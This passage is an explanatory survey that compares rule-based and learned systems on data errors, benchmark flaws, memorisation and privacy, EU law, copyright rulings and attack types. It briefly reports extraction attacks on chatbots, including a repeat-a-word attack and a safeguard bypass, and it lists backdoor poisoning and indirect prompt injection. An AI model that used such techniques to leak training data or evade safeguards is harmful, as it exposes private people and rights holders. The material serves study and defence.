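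The model's area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a combination of many decision trees. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the speaker believes the 1990s networks had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain. People can therefore find problems in a dataset by reading a model trained on it, but that model may miss patterns that a different model learns from the same records.

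An ordinary test would not have caught the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as protective, and correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered its score. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) argues that whether the model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and the uncorrected model is good for that purpose, but it is dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

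The repair also requires the kind of judgement that goes into an expert system. The records contain little evidence of how asthma patients would fare without treatment, so a doctor has to estimate how large the corrected term should be and may get it wrong.

The study gives a rough measure of how much expert judgement can reduce accuracy. In the 1990s, medical experts divided continuous measurements into ranges for the methods that needed them, with ten ranges for age. When Caruana's team gave their new model these ranges instead of the exact values, its area under the curve fell by about 0.01. The experts' ranges were sensible but slightly coarser than the data could support.

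A sensible rule can also fail when the data is badly recorded. In this dataset, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal. A doctor might reasonably dictate the rule "if the heart rate is below 40, admit the patient", which would admit nearly everyone in this dataset. The fitted model treated 0 as a sign of low risk, which suited this data but would be disastrous if another hospital used 0 to record a stopped heart.

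### Wrong answers in the answer key

Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's score. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten datasets commonly used to compare models. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a model on each dataset and flagged examples where the model gave the recorded label a low probability and another label a high one. Each prediction came from a model that had not trained on that example.

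Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them when there were too many to check. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of online doodles. It was about 6 percent for ImageNet, the standard photograph collection.

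These rates are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, they judged 16 percent to be mislabelled, which suggests a total closer to 20 percent. Only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors that the online workers confirmed had one clearly better label. In others, the picture showed two things or the workers could not agree. The experts also initially disagreed about 23 percent of the pictures they reviewed. Two of the three researchers belonged to Cleanlab, which makes software for finding label errors, though they published all the errors for others to inspect.

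Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models overall. The ranking did change when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at mislabelled pictures with a clear correction. On those pictures, the large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes.

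This can lead a developer to pick the worse model. Suppose, for example, that the clinic tests two models on 1,000 patients, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Model A has learned the labellers' habits and repeats 60 of the wrong labels, while model B repeats only 20. There are only two possible answers, so a model that doesn't repeat a wrong label gives the right answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
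| Correct on the 900 good labels | 855 | 846 |
| Matches the 100 wrong labels | 60 | 20 |
| Score with the original labels | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| Correct on those 100 patients | 40 | 80 |
| Score with corrected labels | 89.5% | 92.6% |

The clinic would choose A, although B gives better advice. If the same proportions held in a cleaner test set, A would actually be the better model as long as fewer than about 2.4 percent of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of clearly mislabelled pictures rose from about 3 to 9 percent. A company's own records could easily have an error rate that high.

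Newer tests for language models need harder questions, and their answers are harder to check. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had errors in 42 percent of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and another 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up while the rankings stayed similar, so the faulty problems had made the models look weaker at mathematics than they were.

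Tests of programming ability had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. In July the company withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249.

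Some of the broken tasks reject good programs because the hidden tests check for details that aren't in the instructions, while others accept incomplete programs. The best model passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent were sound. It must therefore have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lax or it guessed the missing details. Unlike FrontierMath's errors, these could raise or lower a score.

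### Why bad data persist

In the 2021 study "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google investigated how such problems arise at work. They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses, such as health care and conservation, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They used the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later in a project. Of those interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 percent two or more in a single project.

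The most common cause of data problems, affecting over half of the interviewees, was physical conditions where the system was used. A developer might train a model on clean pictures and then use it with a camera that collects dust and rain. Other interviewees had to make decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field, or relied on poorly paid data collectors who had little reason to be careful. Some inherited datasets with no explanation of what the columns meant. Teams often discovered these problems only after the system was in use, and then had to collect new data or abandon the work.

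Interviews can't show how common cascades are across the industry or how much they cost, and people may remember their worst projects most clearly. But the accounts resemble the ONCOCIN team's warning about misunderstandings that spread before anyone can run the program.

### Changing a few records

Removing a patient's file from the clinic's archive doesn't affect the written rules, but it may change the fitted model's advice to someone else, depending on the file.

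A very simple learned system might use only white-cell counts to decide whether to reduce a patient's dose. It sets its threshold halfway between the highest count among past patients whose dose the doctors reduced and the lowest among those who got the full dose. If it has four past cases, with reductions at 2.2 and 2.6 and full doses at 3.4 and 4.0, the threshold is 3.0.

| Change to the records | New threshold | Advice at a count of 3.1 |
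|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | full dose |
| remove the patient at 2.2 | 3.0 | full dose |
| remove the patient at 3.4 | 3.3 | reduce |
| relabel the patient at 3.4 as "reduce" | 3.7 | reduce |

The first deletion doesn't change the advice for anyone, because that patient is far from the threshold. Deleting the patient at 3.4 changes the advice for everyone with a count between 3.0 and 3.3, and relabelling that patient changes it for a wider group. The advice for patients with counts of 2 or 5 stays the same in every case.

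Larger models behave in broadly the same way, although nobody can see directly which records matter. Removing a few records at random usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but individual predictions are less stable. In 2021 Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University showed that removing one person's record can change a deep network's decision about somebody else. Jinghan Yang and colleagues studied simple classifiers for which they could estimate each record's influence, and found that they could always reverse a given prediction by relabelling fewer than 2 percent of the training records.

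Those records were carefully chosen, so ordinary clerical errors in 2 percent of the data would not necessarily reverse a typical prediction. However, an attacker who can alter training data could target such records. A bank's decision to turn down a borrower may also depend on how someone labelled a small number of other people in the training data.

### Training on machine-made data

Developers increasingly train models on text and pictures that other models produced, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because such material is common on the web. Mistakes can then pass from one model to the next.

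Suppose the clinic has 100 patient records, one of which describes a rare drug reaction. A crude generator makes 100 artificial records by copying entries at random, and may copy the same one more than once. The chance that it never copies the record of the rare reaction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the clinic discards the originals and makes the next set from the copies, a lost reaction cannot come back, and with enough rounds the records of other unusual patients disappear too.

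Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar loss in real models in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare material and later produced repetitive or absurd text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

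Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in the same year that discarding the old data was the main problem. In practice, new machine-made text joins the human text already on the web, and does not replace it. They worked out the consequences for linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to noisy data. Let c be the error that noise causes in the first model. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error after n generations is

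n × c,

which grows without limit. If every generation trains on the original data and all the generated data so far, the error is at most

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error would be 10c in the first case and no more than about 1.55c in the second. The team found the same contrast in experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules.

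Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a less reassuring result, also for a type of regression. If a fixed share of the training data is machine-made and of lower quality, adding more data in the same proportions can eventually stop helping, even when that share is small. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because an error that stays within a limit doesn't have to keep falling. Keeping real data therefore seems to prevent the kind of collapse in which the error keeps growing, but poor machine-made data can still reduce the benefit of a bigger dataset. Most of these experiments used generated data without checking it first, so developers who keep only programs that pass their tests, or proofs that a checker accepts, have less reason to worry.

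### Practices with measured benefits

Reviewers with limited time find more label errors if they start with the pictures a model has flagged. In the expert review of ImageNet, 41 percent of flagged pictures had label errors, compared with 16 percent of unflagged ones. Online workers found about as many errors among the flagged pictures as the experts did, and spent 5 seconds on each label instead of 67. They were worse at correcting the errors, often accepting the suggested replacement when the experts thought neither label fitted.

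For language models, the clearest gains come from filtering the training data. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, kept the training method fixed and varied only the selection of web text. A model with 7 billion weights trained on the best selection scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a standard knowledge test than the previous best model with openly available training data, and needed 40 percent less computing to train.

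There is less evidence that documentation helps. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, modelled on those for electronic components, stating who collected the data, how, for what purpose and with what known gaps. Berghoff and colleagues also consider such records essential for tracing problems to their source. A datasheet for the pneumonia records could have stated that a heart rate of 0 meant "not measured or assumed normal", and that asthma patients had usually gone to intensive care. In a small experiment by Karen Boyd, published in 2021, engineers who received a datasheet with a problematic dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns about it. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether datasheets also lead to more accurate or safer systems.

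## Does a trained model keep the personal data it learned from?

The clinic's three dosing rules contain general knowledge and nothing about any patient. The program looks up each patient's blood counts in a separate database, and the clinic can restrict who reads it. If a patient asks the clinic to delete her record, a clerk can do so without changing the advice for anyone else, although the clerk may have to find the backup copies too.

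There are exceptions. A case-based system can't work without the past cases it stores, and a rule can be so specific that it identifies someone. If the doctor dictates "if the patient is over 90 and has haemophilia, give a quarter of the dose", and the clinic has only ever had one such patient, anyone who reads the rule learns how the clinic treated her. An intruder who gets into a separate database can copy every record at once. Müller and colleagues note that defences against such break-ins mostly consist of better access control, whichever symbolic method the system uses.

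Training mixes the influence of all the records into the weights, but some records can sometimes still be worked out from the trained model. The simplest learned system in the previous section had one number, a threshold of 3.0, halfway between two patients' white-cell counts of 2.6 and 3.4. The finished program contains no patient records, but someone who knows the threshold and the lower count can calculate the higher one, because 2 × 3.0 − 2.6 = 3.4. The same person learns almost nothing about the other two patients, only that one had a count of 2.6 or less and the other 3.4 or more.

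Nobody can work backwards through a deep network's weights like this, so researchers attack the trained model to see what training data they can extract.

### Extraction and membership inference

A model memorises a training record when it retains the record in a form that someone can recover or detect. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* distinguishes two attacks that exploit memorisation. Training-data extraction recovers the record itself, while membership inference only establishes whether the record was in the training set. Even that can be damaging if the developer trained the model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients.

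To measure extraction, researchers give a language model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues with the exact original words. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) traces this definition to the first large demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). In that study, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2, then picked out those it predicted unusually well, for example much better than a smaller model did. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were verbatim training text, including some people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each extracted sequence came from just one training document, though it could appear several times in that document. The researchers extracted more training text from larger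 models than from smaller ones.

Developers train chatbots further to hold a conversation and to decline some requests. This made chatbots seem safer, but in ChatGPT it hid memorised text without removing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported an attack in which researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text, some of it copied from the training data. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages.

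A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a book an open model retains by calculating the probability that it would reproduce each passage exactly. They multiplied the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting 50 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. At 0.9 per token, the chance is only about 0.5 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book in 50-token passages, each with a probability of at least 50 percent. It had memorised little of most other books they tested.

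In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford reported similar results for commercial chatbots. They gave each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4 percent before refusing to continue. Newer models have since replaced both.

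These figures are a poor guide to a private person's risk, because passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that appeared once. An address on a single page is far less likely to be reproduced than a passage from a famous novel, but the GPT-2 results show that one page is sometimes enough.

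A model also has too little room to keep everything it was trained on. John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any information the models stored about them had to be memorised. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure also applies to larger models, one with 8 billion weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers train such models on as many as 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text, so the model can keep very little of it. Nobody can tell from this calculation whose data the model kept.

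### Detecting who was in the data

Membership inference is possible because a model usually fits its training records slightly better than other records. To measure the effect for one patient, researchers can train many copies of a model, half with her record and half without. Suppose the copies trained with her record give her actual dose a probability of around 0.95, and the others around 0.60. If the clinic's released model gives 0.94, her record was probably in the training data. For a more typical patient, the two figures might be 0.81 and 0.80, which are too close for the attack to work.

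Attacks that try to identify which texts a model was trained on mostly fail against large language models. Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind and colleagues (2025) ran a computationally demanding version on models with up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, the area under the curve stayed below 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Attacks that need less computation do worse. Several that had looked successful had been tested on outside texts written later than the training texts, so they could tell the two apart by date.

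An average can hide a few people whose records are easy to detect, so researchers also report how many members an attack finds while raising very few false alarms. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 of a city's million residents, the attack would flag 100 of them and about 10,000 other people, so only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct. If it still flagged those 100 members but wrongly flagged only 0.001 percent of everyone else, it would make about 10 wrong flags, and roughly 90 percent of its flags would be correct.

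The risk is higher when a developer trains a model on the same small dataset many times, as a hospital might if it adapted a language model to its own letters. An attacker may also trick a chatbot into passing on files it has permission to read. These files are in ordinary storage rather than the model's weights, so their owner can still delete them.

### Limiting what one record can change

Failed attacks don't rule out a better one next year. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and S any set of possible results, such as all models that give a certain patient's dose a probability above 0.9. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such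 D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means the two probabilities must be closer together. The term δ allows for rare results that break the limit, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

With ε = 2 and δ near zero, no result can be more than e², or about 7.4, times likelier with a person's record than without it. An observer who sees the finished model can therefore multiply the odds that it used her record by at most 7.4. Starting from even odds, that gives 7.4 to 1, and

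7.4 / (7.4 + 1) ≈ 88 percent.

The limit holds whatever attack the observer uses and however much else the observer knows, but it depends on where the observer starts:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

The one-number clinic program can't meet the definition for any useful ε and δ. Its threshold is always 3.0 when the data include the patient at 3.4 and always 3.3 when they don't, so anyone who knows the other records can tell from the threshold whether the clinic used hers. To meet the definition, the clinic would have to add some randomness to the threshold.

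For neural networks, developers add the randomness during training. At each step they calculate how far each record would move the weights, cap the size of each movement, add the movements together and add random noise. The cap limits how much any one record can change the model, and the noise masks that change. The noise also obscures patterns the model should learn, especially those found in only a few records. Developers can compensate by averaging over many more records at each step, which takes more computing.

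*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from the start with differential privacy, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Developers have often applied differential privacy only when adapting a finished model to private data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the data used in its original training remain at risk.

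Google gives VaultGemma's privacy budget as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than to each person. If someone is mentioned in two training sequences, the guarantee for both together has an ε of 4. For five sequences, ε is 10, which gives practically no protection, as the table above shows. Actual leakage may be much lower than the limit allows. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of training documents and detected no memorisation in the text it generated next.

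The cost was considerable. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got about 11 percent right, against about 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) had models write about various topics and measured the percentage of their factual claims that were correct:

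| Topics | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Privacy protection can't explain the whole gap, because Google trained Gemma 3 on newer data and with different methods. But it should cause some loss of factual knowledge, because the training procedure has to suppress any fact that appears in only one sequence, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the boiling point of an obscure compound.

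Differential privacy also does not hide general patterns. If the clinic's model learns that doctors reduce the dose for patients who take a certain heart drug, an outsider who knows that a woman takes that drug can guess her dose. The guess would be just as good if she had never visited the clinic.

### Removing a record afterwards

When a patient asks the clinic to remove her data from the fitted model, the reliable method is to delete her record and train the model again. This is exact unlearning, because it produces a model the clinic could have got without ever having the record. Retraining takes seconds for a model with three weights and 1,000 cases, but it can take months and cost many millions of dollars for a large language model.

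In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less computation. The clinic would split its 1,000 cases into ten equal groups, train a separate model on each and let the ten models vote. To delete a record, it would then retrain only one model, on the 99 cases left in that group. But each model is trained on only a tenth of the data and may perform worse, particularly on rare conditions. The method also saves less computation as deletion requests accumulate. If ten patients picked at random ask for deletion in the same week, the clinic will have to retrain six or seven of the ten models on average.

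Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. Typically, the developer trains the model to do badly on the material to be forgotten, while also training it on other material that it should retain. This takes much less computation, but there is usually no proof that the material has gone.

Attempts to make a trained model forget data, known as unlearning, often fail to remove it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested language models after unlearning, both before and after quantisation, a routine step that stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits, they retained 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. Other researchers have recovered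 supposedly forgotten material by briefly training a model on a few unrelated examples.

Unlearning can be detected from a model's answers. Yiwei Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on such answers, and it identified models that had undergone unlearning more than 90 percent of the time when the questions touched on the removed topic. Most of these experiments removed books, news articles or dangerous technical knowledge, so they don't measure how well the methods would erase one private person's data, but they make it hard to accept a developer's word that the methods would succeed.

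Exact unlearning can also reveal information about a deleted record if someone has kept the old model. Anyone who compares the clinic's old threshold of 3.0 with the new one of 3.3 can tell that a record near the threshold was removed.

Operators can also use a filter to block a person's name in a chatbot's output. This may be all the person wanted, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

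### Whether the law treats a model as personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and, in many circumstances, have it corrected or erased. These rights plainly apply to the rule-based clinic's patient database. They apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data, which the law defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

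Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and turns the relationships between them into weights, and in the authority's view no individual weight or group of weights relates to a particular person. It did not think successful extraction attacks changed this, partly because they can take disproportionate effort. On this view, people could use their data protection rights against what a chatbot says about them, but could not demand that its developer retrain the model. The authority also concluded that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, that would not by itself make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

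The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to let anyone extract personal data about the people in its training data, or to reveal that data in response to queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers can offer evidence such as the model's resistance to extraction and membership attacks, or the use of differential privacy. In serious cases, an authority can order a developer to erase a model.

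The board's test fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's argument about fragments. That argument would apply equally to a model that reproduces a whole novel and one that reproduces none of its training text, even though only the first can reveal what it learned. But the board's opinion gives no figure for how unlikely extraction must be, so a developer whose model fails to reproduce a phone number in 10,000 attempts still can't be certain that the model passes.

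In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026), information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, and in February 2026 a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition.

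The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the text keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The same data could be personal for the organisation that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. If the clinic's model revealed the blood counts of "patient 417", that might be personal data for the clinic but not for a company that bought the model.

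Critics think this narrows the law in practice, even though the definition stays the same on paper. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports objections from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, which also opposes a new Article 88bis. On noyb's reading, the law would presume that the legitimate interest of companies that train or use AI outweighs people's privacy, so these companies would not need consent, even for messages posted decades ago. This would affect whether a developer may use personal data, but would not settle whether the trained model contains them.

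None of this is law yet. When The Paypers reported the vote, the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, which it must do before negotiations can begin. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study of another part of the package, which would make it easier for organisations to refuse people's requests for their personal data. Such requests are one of the few ways people can find out what a company has collected about them, including anything it may have used for training.

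### Two courts on copies in the weights

Copyright law raises a similar problem, since a copy of a song inside a model could infringe copyright just as a copy on a disk does. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew a central part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country, and ruled that it was not. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* explains that the judge accepted that Getty's pictures had altered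 the model's weights during training, but found that the model had only learned patterns and features and that its weights never stored the pictures' visual information.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests for the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models store statistical patterns, and that users are responsible for what they prompt. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that GEMA did not have to locate the lyrics in the weights, because it was enough that the model could generate them recognisably. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the court counted the weights as a "reproduction in any form". The court also refused to apply an exception in EU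 law that allows copying for data analysis, because memorised lyrics remain after the analysis.

The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. In Munich, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and anyone could see them in the output. The London judge worked from a finding that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's works. That is probably true of nearly all its training pictures, but not all. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated images from 350,000 of the most frequently repeated captions in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered about a hundred near-copies of training pictures.

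The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard some of the original and still count as copies. The comparison works for a song that the model reproduces recognisably. It fits the rest of the training data less well, because a model can reproduce only a small part of what it learned from, while an MP3 player can play every song on the disk.

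Both 2025 rulings face appeals. OpenAI argues that the Munich court misunderstood how its models work and that the models hold no retrievable copies, as Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April. In London, a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

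The EU's highest court may not address this question in its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, wants it to leave out the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He thinks EU law generally permits training on protected works unless their owners opt out. His opinion is mainly about articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while answering. An answer that recognisably reuses their wording may infringe the publisher's rights. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expect a ruling within months. Fetched articles are easier to deal with than memorised ones,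 because Google can stop its chatbot from retrieving a page without retraining the model.

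## How do attacks on the two kinds of system differ?

An attacker who wants the clinic's rule-based program to give bad advice can change the rules, the blood counts that go in, or the recommendation that comes out. All three require access. The attacker might break into the server that holds the rules, alter a laboratory result on its way to the program, or replace "reduce the dose" with "full dose" before the doctor sees it. The clinic therefore defends the program mainly as it would any other database, by controlling who can log in, encrypting its connections and keeping a record of changes. Berghoff and colleagues treat symbolic systems as traditional IT and argue that only learned systems need new kinds of defence.

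### Tampering with rules and facts

In their study for the BSI, Müller and colleagues say most of their example attacks on symbolic systems are hypothetical, because researchers have published little on the subject. Their conclusions are based on reasoning, and nobody has yet tested them in experiments.

Müller and colleagues point out that readable rules help both defenders and attackers. A doctor may notice an altered threshold, but an intruder can also see in advance what altering it will do. Changes to a deep network's weights are harder to plan. They expect an alteration to go unnoticed longest if it has no effect in normal use and only an indirect connection to the harm. They imagine a driving system that uses written rules about how light reflects off objects. An intruder adds a false rule about a rare kind of lighting and later alters a road sign to match it. The rule doesn't look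 suspicious, and ordinary tests would probably never trigger it.

Some symbolic programs are not readable once they are running. To use a SAT solver, a fast program for logic puzzles, developers translate the problem into a long list of true-or-false conditions, which loses the original structure. Changing one variable can make the result meaningless, and hardly anyone would spot the change by reading the list. Complexity also gives large rule bases some protection. Müller and colleagues note that even a small consistent change to a formal model can take an expert a long time and require specialised software.

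An attacker can also add false facts without changing the rules. In one of the study's examples, a legal program has the rule that an offer and an acceptance create a contract unless the person accepting is exceptional, for instance a child. An attacker who adds the false fact that this person is a child can make the program conclude that there is no contract.

A contradiction can do even more damage in a program that uses classical logic, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program imports medical definitions from an outside source and ends up with both "this drug is safe" and "this drug is not safe". From the first, it can infer "this drug is safe or the patient is pregnant". Because the second says the drug is not safe, the program concludes that the patient is pregnant, and it could prove anything else the same way. ONCOCIN's engine would not have done this,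 because it didn't reason in this general way. Static checks after each import could catch such contradictions, but Müller and colleagues say that suitable tools are rare in practice.

Flooding, the crudest attack in the study, requires no knowledge of the rules. The attacker sends so many requests that the program can't answer the legitimate ones.

### Learning where the threshold is

People can sometimes get around a fixed rule without any access to the system. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split larger sums into several deposits below the limit. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and banks now also look for suspicious series of smaller deposits.

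Keeping a threshold secret helps only if outsiders can't test it repeatedly. If the threshold could be any of 10,000 whole-dollar amounts and each response halves the possibilities, 14 responses are enough to identify it, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000. A bank can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts or varying the cases it selects for review.

People can also exploit the boundaries of learned systems. Müller and colleagues describe a Bayesian network that flags unusual card payments. A thief with a stolen card first makes and cancels bookings that suggest a trip, so that a later car rental at the destination no longer looks unusual. The thief has to understand which payments the system treats as normal, but doesn't need to break into it or know any of its probabilities.

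### Many small changes at once

NIST's standard names for attacks on learned systems come from a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Five of them are compared here with what someone might do to the clinic's written rules:

| NIST's name | What the attacker does to a learned system | Nearest equivalent for the written rules |
|---|---|---|
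| Evasion | alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong | alters a blood count so that it crosses a threshold |
| Data poisoning | alters training records | edits the rules or misleads the doctor who dictates them |
| Backdoor poisoning | alters training records so that a secret trigger changes the output | adds a rule that applies only to a secret code |
| Model extraction | works out a model from its answers | works out the thresholds from the program's advice |
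| Indirect prompt injection | hides instructions in text that a model will read | none, if the program treats every entry only as a value |

The taxonomy also covers extraction of training data and membership inference.

Evasion attacks use adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. A simple formula shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores a picture the way the clinic's model scores a patient, but with one weight for each of n colour values:

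z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker can change each value by at most ε. Raising a value with a positive weight increases the score, and so does lowering a value with a negative weight. Each change adds ε times the size of the weight, so together they add

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

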